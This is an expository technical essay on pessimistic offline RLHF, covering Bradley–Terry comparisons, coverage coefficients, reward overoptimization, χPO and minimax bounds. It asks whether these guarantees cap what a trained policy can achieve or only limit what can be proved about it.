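# Whether pessimistic RLHF bounds limit what a trained policy can do or only what can be proved about it

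## Training on fixed human comparisons, and two readings of its guarantees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. In RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then train the model to produce more answers of the kind that people pick. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

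Pessimistic training is a cautious variant of RLHF. Its theorems guarantee that a model trained on a fixed set of comparisons will be nearly as good as any alternative that the comparisons cover well. This could mean that such training cannot produce anything much better than what the data cover, or that it may do so but nobody can prove it from those data.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

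The theory treats a language model as a *policy* π, which gives the probability π(a|x) of each response a to each prompt x. Training starts from a *reference policy*, π_ref, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the offline setting, in which developers draw a prompt, sample two responses independently from π_ref and ask a person which is better. They collect n comparisons this way and no more.

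To turn choices into numbers, the theory assumes that every response has a true reward r*(x,a), which nobody observes, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r*(x,a)) / [exp(r*(x,a)) + exp(r*(x,b))]

The chance that a response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can be used to estimate how far apart two responses are, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

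Developers then look for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. In practice they take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and train it on the comparisons. The result is a fitted reward, r̂. Finally they train the policy to score highly on r̂, usually with a penalty for drifting from π_ref. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. No person looks at the new responses along the way. (Other methods do collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes.)

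The quantity of interest is the *true value* of a policy, J(π): the average of r* over prompts and over the responses that the policy gives. A *comparator* is any policy against which a theorem measures the learned one, π̂. How much the data can reveal about a comparator depends on how often π_ref produced the responses that the comparator favours. The *coverage coefficient* measures this:

C^π = the average, over responses drawn from π, of π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)

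Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and π_ref gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. A policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and one that always answers B has a coefficient of 1/0.01, or 100. An even mixture of the two has a coefficient of 0.5 × (0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.01), or about 25. A large coefficient means the data contain little information about the policy. In this example, only about 20 out of 1,000 comparisons will compare A with B. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) defines the coefficient using the largest ratio, while Huang and colleagues use the average.

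This calculation does not use the quality of B, so B's coefficient is 100 whether B is much better or much worse than A.

### Thin data, overoptimization and pessimism

Suppose people preferred B in 14 of those 20 comparisons. The best estimate is that B's reward exceeds A's by 0.85, so a policy trained greedily on the fitted reward will answer B. But a standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.1 to 1.8, so B may be worse. The risk is modest when only one response is uncertain. But a language model chooses among an enormous number of responses, nearly all of them rare or absent in the data, and the reward model will greatly overestimate some of them. Training the policy to increase the fitted reward pushes it towards those overestimated responses.

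The result is *overoptimization*, a fall in true reward while the fitted reward keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later declined. When they picked the highest-scoring of many sampled responses, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). More comparisons gave higher gold scores and a milder decline.

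Huang and colleagues ask whether the decline occurs because the data may contain too little information for any method to avoid it, or because algorithms use the data poorly. They mostly attribute it to the algorithms, and they favour pessimism as the remedy. In its simplest form, the developer computes a *lower confidence bound* for each policy, L(π), a number that J(π) exceeds with high probability, and chooses the policy with the highest L(π). In the example, if A's reward is set to zero, B's lower bound is about −0.1, so the pessimistic choice is A, even though B's estimated reward is higher. With 10,000 comparisons, about 200 of them between A and B, and people still preferring B 70% of the time, the interval for B's reward would run from about 0.5 to 1.2, and the pessimistic choice would be B.

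Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that greedy training on the fitted reward can do much worse than their pessimistic method. In a problem they constructed with four responses, greedy training falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. The pessimistic method's shortfall on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

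This advantage is usually described in terms of coverage. Guarantees for greedy training typically require *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the error depends on the largest C^π among all the policies that training might return, because any of them could have a badly overestimated value. If one of these policies always gives a response that π_ref produces once in a trillion tries, the largest coefficient is at least a trillion. Pessimistic training requires only *single-policy coverage*, where the error depends on the coefficient of the chosen comparator. The theorem applies to every comparator at once, with a tight bound for those that the data cover well and a useless one for the rest. However, the pessimistic rule in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with a policy's coverage coefficient, so whoever runs it must know that coefficient for every candidate policy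 as well as the size of the estimation error.

### A ceiling, or a limit on proof

On the first reading, coverage imposes a *capability ceiling*, meaning that training cannot produce a policy with J(π̂) above some number U set by what the data cover. On the second, coverage imposes a *certification limit*, meaning that the data restrict how high a lower bound on J(π̂) anyone can prove. J(π̂) itself may lie anywhere above that bound.

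The ceiling reading has some support. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic policies as avoiding poorly covered regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high". The policy avoided B in this way at 1,000 comparisons. If people do prefer B 70% of the time, the policy missed a real improvement because of pessimism. But that loss came from applying the selection rule to that dataset, and it disappeared with more data. The coverage theorem does not set a ceiling, since it bounds J(π̂) from below.

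Another example from Huang and colleagues shows how much the two readings can differ. There are four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The developer knows that a₀ has reward 1/2, that a₃ has reward 0, and that one of a₁ and a₂ has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. With a probability that settles near 13% as n grows, none of the n comparisons includes a₁ or a₂, and both possibilities then fit the data equally well. A greedy developer who breaks the tie by tossing a coin is equally likely to get a policy with reward 1 or one with reward 0. Training on these data can therefore produce a policy with reward 1, but the developer has no grounds for believing that it has done so.

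"Nobody can prove it" can mean three different things here, and the example separates them:

- **What one proof shows.** Huang and colleagues' theorem for χPO, their pessimistic training method, guarantees a value no worse than 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√n. A sharper analysis of the same method might shrink that term.
- **What any method could guarantee from the same data.** Here the answer is exactly 1/2. Whatever weight a policy places on a₁ and a₂, one of the two possibilities leaves it with a value of at most 1/2, and the data cannot rule that possibility out. Better mathematics will not help.
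- **What any evidence could show.** A few dozen new comparisons between a₁ and a₂ would almost certainly settle which is better, and a policy that gives the winner would then have a well-supported value of 1.

Huang and colleagues call their guarantee "effectively the best one can hope for in the purely offline setting". In context, this refers to what a method can guarantee from a fixed dataset, though it is easy to misread as a claim about how good the resulting policy can be.

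A theorem that established a ceiling would need the opposite inequality, an upper bound on the true reward of every policy that anyone could learn from the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove such a bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, each response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses without regard to reward. After M comparisons, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the highest-reward response among those 2M. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound from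 about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Ceilings of this kind exist, but this one depends heavily on independence. Real reward models generalize from the responses in their training data to similar ones. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the gains came from responses to 128 test prompts that were absent from the training data. The peak gains did grow about as slowly as the formula predicts. A curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, but a curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to choose between them, and neither curve levels off. This is good evidence that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for a fixed limit.

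### Whose reward, and beyond which humans

The coverage coefficient does not include human ability. The reference policy is a model, and it may assign a fair probability to an answer that no person could have written, and almost none to a plain sentence, even if people could easily write it. Whether training on human comparisons can take a model "beyond human" therefore depends on what the phrase means.

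It can mean better than the responses people wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained to summarize Reddit posts, that met this standard. Labellers preferred its summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length, although ordinary posters' summaries are easy to beat. The researchers gathered comparisons in repeated batches, so this was not training on a single fixed dataset.

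A more demanding meaning is that the answers are better than anything people could write, in a domain where people can still tell which of two answers is better. For example, a reader may be able to check a proof they could never have found. Human comparisons remain informative in such cases because judging an answer is easier than producing one.

The most demanding meaning is "better in ways that people cannot judge". If a labeller reads two long-term plans and cannot work out the consequences of either, their choice is a guess or a response to something superficial, such as tone.

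The theorems apply equally to all these cases, because they assume that the true reward is the one the labels express. Zhu and colleagues define it as the ground-truth reward "provided by a human", and Huang and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for r*. If labellers consistently favour confident errors, then r* is higher for confident errors, and a policy that makes more of them has a higher J(π). Labellers can favour poor answers on easy tasks too. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier summarization project rated its summaries highly, while the project's researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained and monitored their own labellers closely, until the labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). This remedy requires someone who can judge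 the answers better than the labellers do. Where nobody can, a bound on J(π) may be correct without showing whether the answers are good.

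## Upper-bound theorems set a floor under the learned policy

A suboptimality bound is an upper limit on J(π) − J(π̂), the amount by which the learned policy π̂ falls short of a comparator π. Rearranging it gives a lower limit on J(π̂), so the coverage theorems don't limit how well the policy can perform. The proof also shows how the policy could do better than the guarantee.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

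Jiang and Xie derive the guarantee in the simplest case, with one prompt and a short list of options. The developer has tried each option some number of times and seen its reward, and uses these rewards to compute an interval for each option, so that with high probability every interval contains its option's true value. The pessimistic rule is to choose the option whose interval has the highest lower end.

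Call the chosen option â and let a be any other. The true value of â is at least its lower end L(â), and L(â) is at least L(a), because â won the selection. Hence

J(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a) = J(a) − [J(a) − L(a)]

The chosen option â falls short of a by at most J(a) − L(a), which is how far the lower end of a's interval falls below its true value. The widths of the other intervals don't affect this bound. Jiang and Xie first compare â with the best option, then note that the same argument works for any other option. So if the best option has a wide interval, comparing â with a good option that has a narrow one still gives a useful guarantee.

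The same argument works for policies, and an exact identity lies behind it:

J(π̂) − J(π) = [J(π̂) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − L(π)] − [J(π) − L(π)]

This holds for any numbers L, since the L terms cancel. The first bracket is how far the lower bound underestimates the learned policy, which is zero or more whenever the bound is valid. The second is the margin by which the learned policy won the selection, so it is also zero or more. The third is how far the lower bound underestimates the comparator. The theorem follows from replacing the first two brackets with zero and keeping the third. The result is correct but omits the two terms that could put the learned policy ahead of the comparator.

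Here is an example with three options:

| Option | True value | Interval | Guaranteed limit on B's shortfall | B's actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.65–0.75 | – | – |
| C | 0.95 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.45 | −0.21 |

Pessimism picks B because its lower bound, 0.65, is the highest, and the developer can certify a value of at least 0.65. The theorem guarantees only that B is at most 0.02 worse than A. B is actually 0.14 better (0.09 + 0.07 − 0.02), because B's lower bound underestimates its value by 0.09 and is 0.07 above A's lower bound, which underestimates A's value by 0.02. The same calculation for C gives 0.09 + 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.21, so pessimism has missed a much better option.

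The developer can prove more about A than the theorem establishes. A's value is at most 0.62 and B's is at least 0.65, so B is better by at least 0.03.

The intervals' upper ends offer some support for the ceiling reading. B cannot be worth more than 0.75, so it can exceed its certified value by at most 0.10. Pessimism also tends to favour options with narrow intervals, which have little room to exceed their certified values. But this limit applies once the developer has chosen B, and a different rule can lead to a different choice from the same intervals. Jiang and Xie point out that a cautious developer might guard against low reward or against high *regret*, the gap between the chosen option and the best one. The worst possible regret is 0.42 for A (if A is worth 0.58 and C is worth 1.00), 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. A developer who minimizes worst-case regret therefore picks C and gets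 0.95, but can certify only 0.50. The intervals could have looked the same if C had been worth 0.50, and this developer would then have done much worse than the one who picked B.

### Why all the bounds must hold together

The first bracket in the identity is safe only if the lower bound is valid for the policy the developer chose, and that choice depended on the data. If 1,000 policies each have their own 95% interval, about 25 of the lower ends will lie above the policy's true value, and choosing the policy with the highest lower end tends to select one of these. The theorems therefore require all the bounds to hold at once, which makes each interval wider. In the simplest versions, the squared width grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

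*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this selection effect *spurious correlation*. The paper studies multi-step decisions and splits the learned policy's shortfall against the optimal policy into three parts that match the brackets above. Spurious correlation is the overestimation of the learned policy. *Optimization error* is any failure to choose the policy with the best estimate. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the estimation error for the optimal policy.

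The paper illustrates the first part with options that are all worth exactly zero. If each of 100 such options is observed once, with noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. A developer who picks the option with the highest estimate would expect a reward of about 2.5 and get zero. If some options have many observations and others few, the one with the highest estimate will usually be poorly measured.

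Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty at least as large as the estimation error. Spurious correlation then contributes zero or less to the shortfall, and so does optimization error if the policy maximizes the penalized estimate. They drop both terms, which leaves intrinsic uncertainty, and this is at most twice the total penalty along the path the optimal policy would take. The single-option argument drops the same two terms.

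Their abstract calls the pessimistic policy the "best effort" among all policies, "as no other policies can do better". The claim rests on a minimax result, which concerns the hardest problem in a class, so it does not rule out a better choice on a particular problem, such as C in the example above.

### Comparisons with a linear reward

In RLHF nobody observes a reward, so the developer must build L from comparisons. Zhu and colleagues do this by assuming that the true reward is linear, r*(x,a) = θ*·φ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is a list of d known numbers, or *features*, that describe a prompt and response, and θ* is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, they suggest removing the last layer of the pretrained network and using the output of the remaining layers as the features. They also assume the Bradley–Terry formula and known limits on the sizes of the features and weights.

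Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, first finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. It then forms a region around them that contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. The region is narrow in directions that many comparisons have measured and wide in the others. L(π) is the lowest value that any weights in the region assign to π, and the method returns the policy with the highest L(π).

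Zhu and colleagues state their theorem against the optimal policy and add in a remark that any other policy can replace it. With the regularization that they recommend, it becomes this floor:

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − c · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)] · K(π), for every policy π at once

The constant c does not depend on the problem, and n is the number of comparisons. The coverage term K(π) is large when the average features of π differ from a chosen baseline in directions that the comparisons measured poorly. The factor γ depends on the largest reward that the assumptions allow. 1/γ is about 5 if rewards cannot exceed 1 in size, and about 150 if they can reach 5. When reward gaps are large, people choose almost unanimously, so their choices contain little information about the size of the gap.

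The floors for all comparators hold at once because they depend on the same event, that the region contains θ*. The developer can therefore rely on the highest one. A minimax lower bound in the same paper has the same dependence on d, n and coverage, so no method can improve this rate across the whole class of problems.

The problem they use to show that greedy training fails has a surprising feature. It has four responses, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

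| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

People compare a₁ with a₂ n − 1 times and a₂ with a₃ once. The first two responses differ only in the second feature, so their comparisons give an accurate estimate of its weight. The first feature's weight depends entirely on the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. People pick the worse response in that comparison about 27% of the time, which gives the fitted weight the wrong sign. A greedy policy then chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.0 compared with a₄. Zhu and colleagues multiply a 26% chance of the wrong answer by a 50% chance that the other comparisons are reasonably typical to get an average loss of at least 0.1. Raising n doesn't help, because all the extra comparisons are between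 a₁ and a₂.

The best response, a₄, never appears in a comparison, but it is well covered because it differs from a₃ only in the second feature, which the data measure n − 1 times. With a₃ as the baseline, K is close to 1 for a₄, while for a₁ and a₂ it grows like √n and cancels the benefit of more data. Once the limit on the pessimistic method's shortfall is below 0.1, the method must choose a₄, since the next-best response is 0.1 worse. Pessimistic training can therefore choose a response that nobody has judged, and its guarantee covers that response.

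By contrast, the coverage coefficient C^π, which compares response probabilities, would be infinite for a policy that always gives a₄ if the reference policy never produced it. How far the floor extends beyond the responses in the data depends on what the developer can assume about how rewards generalize. Linearity in known features is a strong assumption, because if the pretrained features leave out something that people care about, the region may not contain the true reward, and L would no longer be a valid lower bound. Zhu and colleagues also analyse nonlinear rewards, but their error bound then includes a term that stays positive however many comparisons the developer collects, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

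### Measuring from a baseline

K(π) needs a baseline because comparisons measure only differences between rewards. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them measures the second weight but not the first, so the uncertainty about either response's absolute reward can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting (1, 0) from both removes the unmeasured part, and the coverage number falls to 1 or less. The subtraction does not change which policy has the higher true value, but L now bounds the policy's gain over the baseline.

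The natural baseline is the reference policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse training that maximizes reward minus η times the KL divergence from the reference policy, and they write J for this combined objective. One version of their method penalizes the uncertainty in a policy's average features, measured from the reference policy's average. The reference policy then has no uncertainty relative to itself, so its penalty is zero. The theorem implies that the learned policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the combined objective, however poor the coverage is. The reference policy has no KL penalty either. It follows that

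true reward of π̂ ≥ true reward of π_ref + η · KL(π̂‖π_ref)

This is a guaranteed improvement if the reward is linear and the confidence bound holds. A policy that has moved far from the reference policy must have gained at least η times that distance. If the data support no improvement, the method can stay at the reference policy, where the formula gives a gain of zero.

A second version, easier to run with standard training methods, penalizes each response separately. Its theorem keeps one of the terms that the other proofs drop. When a policy maximizes an estimated reward minus a KL penalty, it beats a comparator on that objective by exactly η times KL(π‖π̂), the KL divergence from the learned policy to the comparator. This margin is the second bracket of the identity, and Xiong and colleagues subtract it from their bound on the shortfall. Suppose a comparator gives two responses equally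 often, the learned policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, and η is 0.1. The term is then about 0.05. The bound still omits the first bracket, the underestimation of the learned policy itself.

### χPO's guarantee

χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, does not need linear rewards. It modifies *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO relies on a fact about KL-penalized training. If a policy π is optimal for some reward with penalty strength β, that reward must equal β·log z plus a constant for each prompt, where z = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). So every policy implies a reward function, and DPO looks for the policy whose implied rewards best explain people's choices.

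χPO replaces log z with z + log z and clips very large differences in implied reward. For a response that has become 100 times likelier, the expression goes from 4.6 to 104.6. The extra term corresponds to a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient C^π apart from constants. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy χPO returns is the best one for its own implied reward minus this penalty and a KL penalty. A policy therefore pays for poor coverage directly, and nobody has to compute a confidence region. (The same penalty also caps how much likelier any response can become, which the guarantee does not need as a separate assumption.)

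The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards between 0 and R_max. It also assumes that the set of policies Π under consideration includes the one that would be optimal for the penalized objective if the true reward were known, and that the differences in implied reward never exceed a limit V_max. Write

ε = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √[log(|Π|/δ) / n]

With probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's policy satisfies

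J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − c · (ε√C^π + βC^π + ε²/β), for every policy π at once

The first term comes from error in the fitted rewards. They are accurate to within roughly ε on responses that the reference policy typically gives, and moving to the comparator's responses magnifies the error by up to about √C^π. The second term is the penalty that the comparator would incur. The third allows for χPO still overestimating its own policy's reward. That overestimate grows with the square root of the policy's divergence from π_ref, while the penalty grows in proportion to the divergence, so the penalty eventually overtakes it. The overestimate can exceed the penalty by at most order ε²/β.

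For χPO, the first bracket in the identity can be slightly negative, and the third term accounts for that. The proof still drops the second bracket, and it uses the worst possible value of the first bracket, whatever the true value is.

In Huang and colleagues' four-response example from the previous section, the floor depends on the choice of comparator. With the safe response a₀ as the comparator, the floor approaches 1/2 because a₀ has a coverage coefficient of only 2. The response with reward 1 is a higher-value comparator but gives no useful guarantee, because its coefficient is 2n. Its error term includes ε√(2n), which does not shrink as n grows, since ε shrinks like 1/√n.

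The penalty strength β also has to suit the comparator. The error is smallest when β is about ε/√C^π, which makes all three terms equal. The table gives the total error in units of ε, leaving out the constant c, for the policies in the two-response example from the previous section:

| Penalty strength | Always A (C = 1.01) | Even mixture (C ≈ 25) | Always B (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = ε | 3 | 31 | 111 |
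| β = ε/5 | 6 | 15 | 35 |
| β = ε/10 | 11 | 18 | 30 |

Huang and colleagues recommend setting β = ε when the developer has no prior knowledge. The guarantee then holds for every comparator but worsens in proportion to C^π. If β is instead tuned to one comparator, the error for that comparator grows only with √C^π, and the others get a weaker guarantee. When the policies come from a set of bounded reward functions, Huang and colleagues show that some β achieves the √C^π rate for all comparators at once. They add that it is unclear how to find this β from data, because it depends on the policies' true values and coverage coefficients.

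### A suboptimality bound is not a certificate

One limit on reading these theorems as floors concerns the comparator. If it is the truly optimal policy, as in the main theorems of Zhu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, the learned policy cannot outperform it, so the two dropped brackets can never add up to more than the third. The same is true when the comparator is the best policy in a restricted set that includes the learned policy. Neither cap comes from the data. The optimal policy is the one with the highest true reward, however rarely the reference policy would have produced its answers.

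The other, more practical limit is that knowing a policy is at most 0.02 worse than A is useful only if A's approximate value is known. A suboptimality bound relates two unknown numbers, J(π̂) and J(π), and the size of the gap depends on the comparator's coverage, C^π. A developer can estimate C^π for a policy they already have by sampling responses and comparing probabilities, but usually can't for the best policy, because they don't have it. A *computed certificate* is a number, such as the 0.65 in the example, that the developer can calculate from the data before anyone learns the true value.

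Zhu and colleagues' method can, at least in principle, provide a numerical floor. To choose the policy, it calculates L(π̂), a lower bound on the gain over the baseline. To trust this number, the developer needs a valid value for the constant in the width of the confidence region, a valid limit on the rewards, and features in which the reward really is linear. χPO returns a policy without such a number. Its theorem guarantees a rate of improvement with more data, but the unspecified constant c alone prevents anyone from calculating a value.

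Even with c = 1, the formula would give no useful floor on a large model's performance. With rewards between 0 and 1, V_max = 2, 100,000 comparisons, and every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters counted as a separate policy, ε is about 13,000. That puts the floor far below zero, and J(π̂) cannot be negative in this setting anyway. A finer measure of the model's complexity would lower ε, perhaps by a great deal.

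A developer can compute a lower bound on a policy's value without knowing the coverage coefficient. For decisions with several steps, Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps all the value functions that are consistent with the data and takes the lowest value that any of them gives to the policy. This bound is loose when coverage is poor. The theorem requires the bound to be valid for every policy that the method might choose, but tight only for the comparator. These are the conditions on the first and third brackets of the identity.

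Jiang and Xie also describe how to evaluate a finished policy on data not used to train it. The developer takes logged responses with known rewards, multiplies each reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability of that response to the old policy's, and averages the results. Because the policy is already fixed, the error bound has to hold only for that policy and doesn't depend on how many others the developer could have chosen. With rewards between 0 and 1, ratios of at most 4 and 10,000 logged responses, the error bound is around 0.035 at 95% confidence, up to a constant factor. But the ratios multiply over a sequence. If the new policy can make each token (a word or piece of a word) up to 1.1 times likelier, a 100-token response can become almost 14,000 times likelier, and the error bound grows with the square root of that number. The method also requires a reward for each response,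 which comparisons alone don't provide.

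## Lower-bound theorems show what no method can promise from the same data

A minimax lower bound applies to every possible method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. It has this form:

For every method, there is a problem in the class on which J(best policy) − J(π̂) is at least r on average.

The average is over the random data, and r usually shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. The hard problem can differ from one method to the next. No single problem is hard for every method, because a method that ignores the data and always returns that problem's best policy has no shortfall on it.

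*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) defines the *minimax risk* as the smallest worst-case shortfall any method can achieve. Analysing one algorithm gives an upper limit on this risk, but a lower limit needs an argument that covers all algorithms.

### Two worlds with similar data

The usual argument compares two *worlds*, meaning complete descriptions of the true rewards. Suppose a dataset contains 20 comparisons between responses A and B. People prefer B 60% of the time in one world and A 60% of the time in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better response's reward is higher by 0.41 in both worlds.

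We can compare four rules for choosing between responses A and B. The pessimistic rule answers B only if the whole 95% interval for B's lead over A is above zero, so B needs at least 15 of the 20 votes. The greedy rule follows the majority and tosses a coin if there is a tie. The optimistic rule answers B unless the whole interval is below zero, which happens when B gets 5 votes or fewer. The fourth rule ignores the votes.

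| Rule | Chance of error if B is better | Chance of error if A is better | Average loss if B is better | Average loss if A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 87% | 0.2% | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Greedy | 19% | 19% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Optimistic | 0.2% | 87% | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.41 |

Each rule other than the greedy one does very well in one world and badly in the other. No rule can do very well in both, because a count of 11 votes for B can occur in either world and a rule has to treat it the same way in both. The *total variation distance* between the two worlds' data, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is about 63%. A rule's chance of answering B can differ between the worlds by at most this much, so its two error rates add up to at least 37%. Its average loss is therefore at least 0.075 in one of the worlds. This argument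 is called Le Cam's two-point method.

With 200 comparisons, the greedy rule would err only about 0.2% of the time in either world. For the problem to stay hard as the number of comparisons n grows, the gap between the worlds has to shrink like 1/√n, which is why so many minimax bounds shrink at that rate. But if the data never include B, the worlds produce identical data whatever the gap, so more comparisons of the same kind don't help.

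The argument also requires that no response is good in both worlds. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives an example with three options where this requirement fails. In one world, option x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. In the other, these values are swapped. Option z is worth slightly less than 1 in both. If z is worth 0.99, choosing it loses only 0.01 in either world, so the developer doesn't need to find out which world is real.

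### Pessimism, greed and optimism have the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied how pessimism affects worst-case performance. In their setting, a developer must pick one of k options, whose true values lie between 0 and 1. The developer has nᵢ noisy observations of option i's reward, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.

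Their lower bound on worst-case regret, with the options numbered from least to most observed, is

c · max over m of √[max(1, log m) / n_m]

Setting m = 1 gives c/√n_min, where n_min is the count for the least-observed option. More observations of the other options don't improve this. The proof uses the fact that a method's worst case is at least as bad as its average over any chosen set of problems. For a single scarce option, Xiao and colleagues average over two problems, one where that option is worth Δ more than its rival and one where it is worth Δ less, and obtain a regret of at least 1/(13√n_min). The log m term comes from a different set of problems, in which one of m options is better than the rest. When all m options have few observations, the highest of the other m − 1 noisy estimates often exceeds the estimate for the best one.

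They then analysed a family of rules that pick the option with the highest value of

average observed reward + α/√nᵢ

Each option's confidence interval extends β/√nᵢ on either side of its average. Setting α = −β gives the pessimistic rule, α = 0 the greedy rule, and α = β the optimistic rule. For every α between −β and β, the worst-case regret is at most 12√[log(k/δ)/n_min], where δ is a small error probability that depends on k and n_min. This upper bound matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

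If all the intervals are valid, each option's adjusted score is within two interval half-widths of its true value, so the true value of the highest-scoring option is below the best by at most four half-widths of the least-observed option's interval. The proof also holds if α differs from option to option, so a rule that is optimistic about some options and pessimistic about others, for no reason, has the same guarantee.

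The guarantee is also loose. With 100 options and 10,000 observations of each, it only limits regret to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so matching it is a weak reason to prefer any of the rules.

Zhu and colleagues proved that greedy training can fail on a problem where pessimism succeeds, which may seem to contradict this result. The difference lies in the class of problems. Suppose option S is worth 0.6 and has a million observations, while option T has only one:

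- **If T is worth 0.4,** the greedy rule picks it 42% of the time and loses 0.08 on average, however many more observations of S arrive. The pessimistic rule loses almost nothing.
- **If T is worth 0.8,** the greedy rule again loses 0.08 on average, while the pessimistic rule almost always picks S and loses 0.2.

Xiao and colleagues allow both possibilities. Results that favour pessimism usually limit how poorly the data may cover the best policy, or let the bound depend on that coverage. Ji and colleagues, for example, consider only problems where the best policy makes no response more than C* times as likely as the reference policy does. A small enough C* excludes the case where T is best. So the minimax argument for pessimism depends on the data already covering the best policy well, which is doubtful when the aim is a policy much better than the one that produced the data.

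### When pessimism picks a bad option

Xiao and colleagues also derived bounds that depend on which options are observed many times. Pessimism has low regret if at least one good option is observed many times. Optimism has low regret if, for some good option, every worse option is observed many times. Their bound for the greedy rule requires both conditions to hold for the same good option.

Pessimism therefore fails when only bad options have many observations. Suppose several options worth 0.2 have 10,000 observations each, and several worth 0.8 have one each. The lower ends of the intervals are close to 0.2 for the bad options and usually below zero for the good ones, so pessimism picks a bad option. Optimism picks a good one, because only the good options have high upper ends. If the observation counts are swapped, pessimism picks a good option and optimism picks a bad one.

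Xiao and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 options whose values ran from 1 downwards in steps of 0.01. They built four datasets and ran each rule 500 times on each:

| How the observations were spread | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 30% on the best option, the rest spread evenly | Pessimistic |
| 30% on the tenth-best option, the rest spread evenly | Pessimistic |
| Very few on the best option, the rest spread evenly | Optimistic |
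| Very few on each of the ten best options, the rest spread evenly | Optimistic |

The conditions that suit optimism are rarer. If the m of k options with many observations are chosen at random, the bound for optimism can be better than the bound for pessimism only when those are the m worst options. With 10 options, 5 of them well observed, the probability is 1 in 252. Xiao and colleagues also compared actual regret on up to 10,000 random problems for each number of options. Pessimism and optimism were each best on half the problems with two options, but the share on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew.

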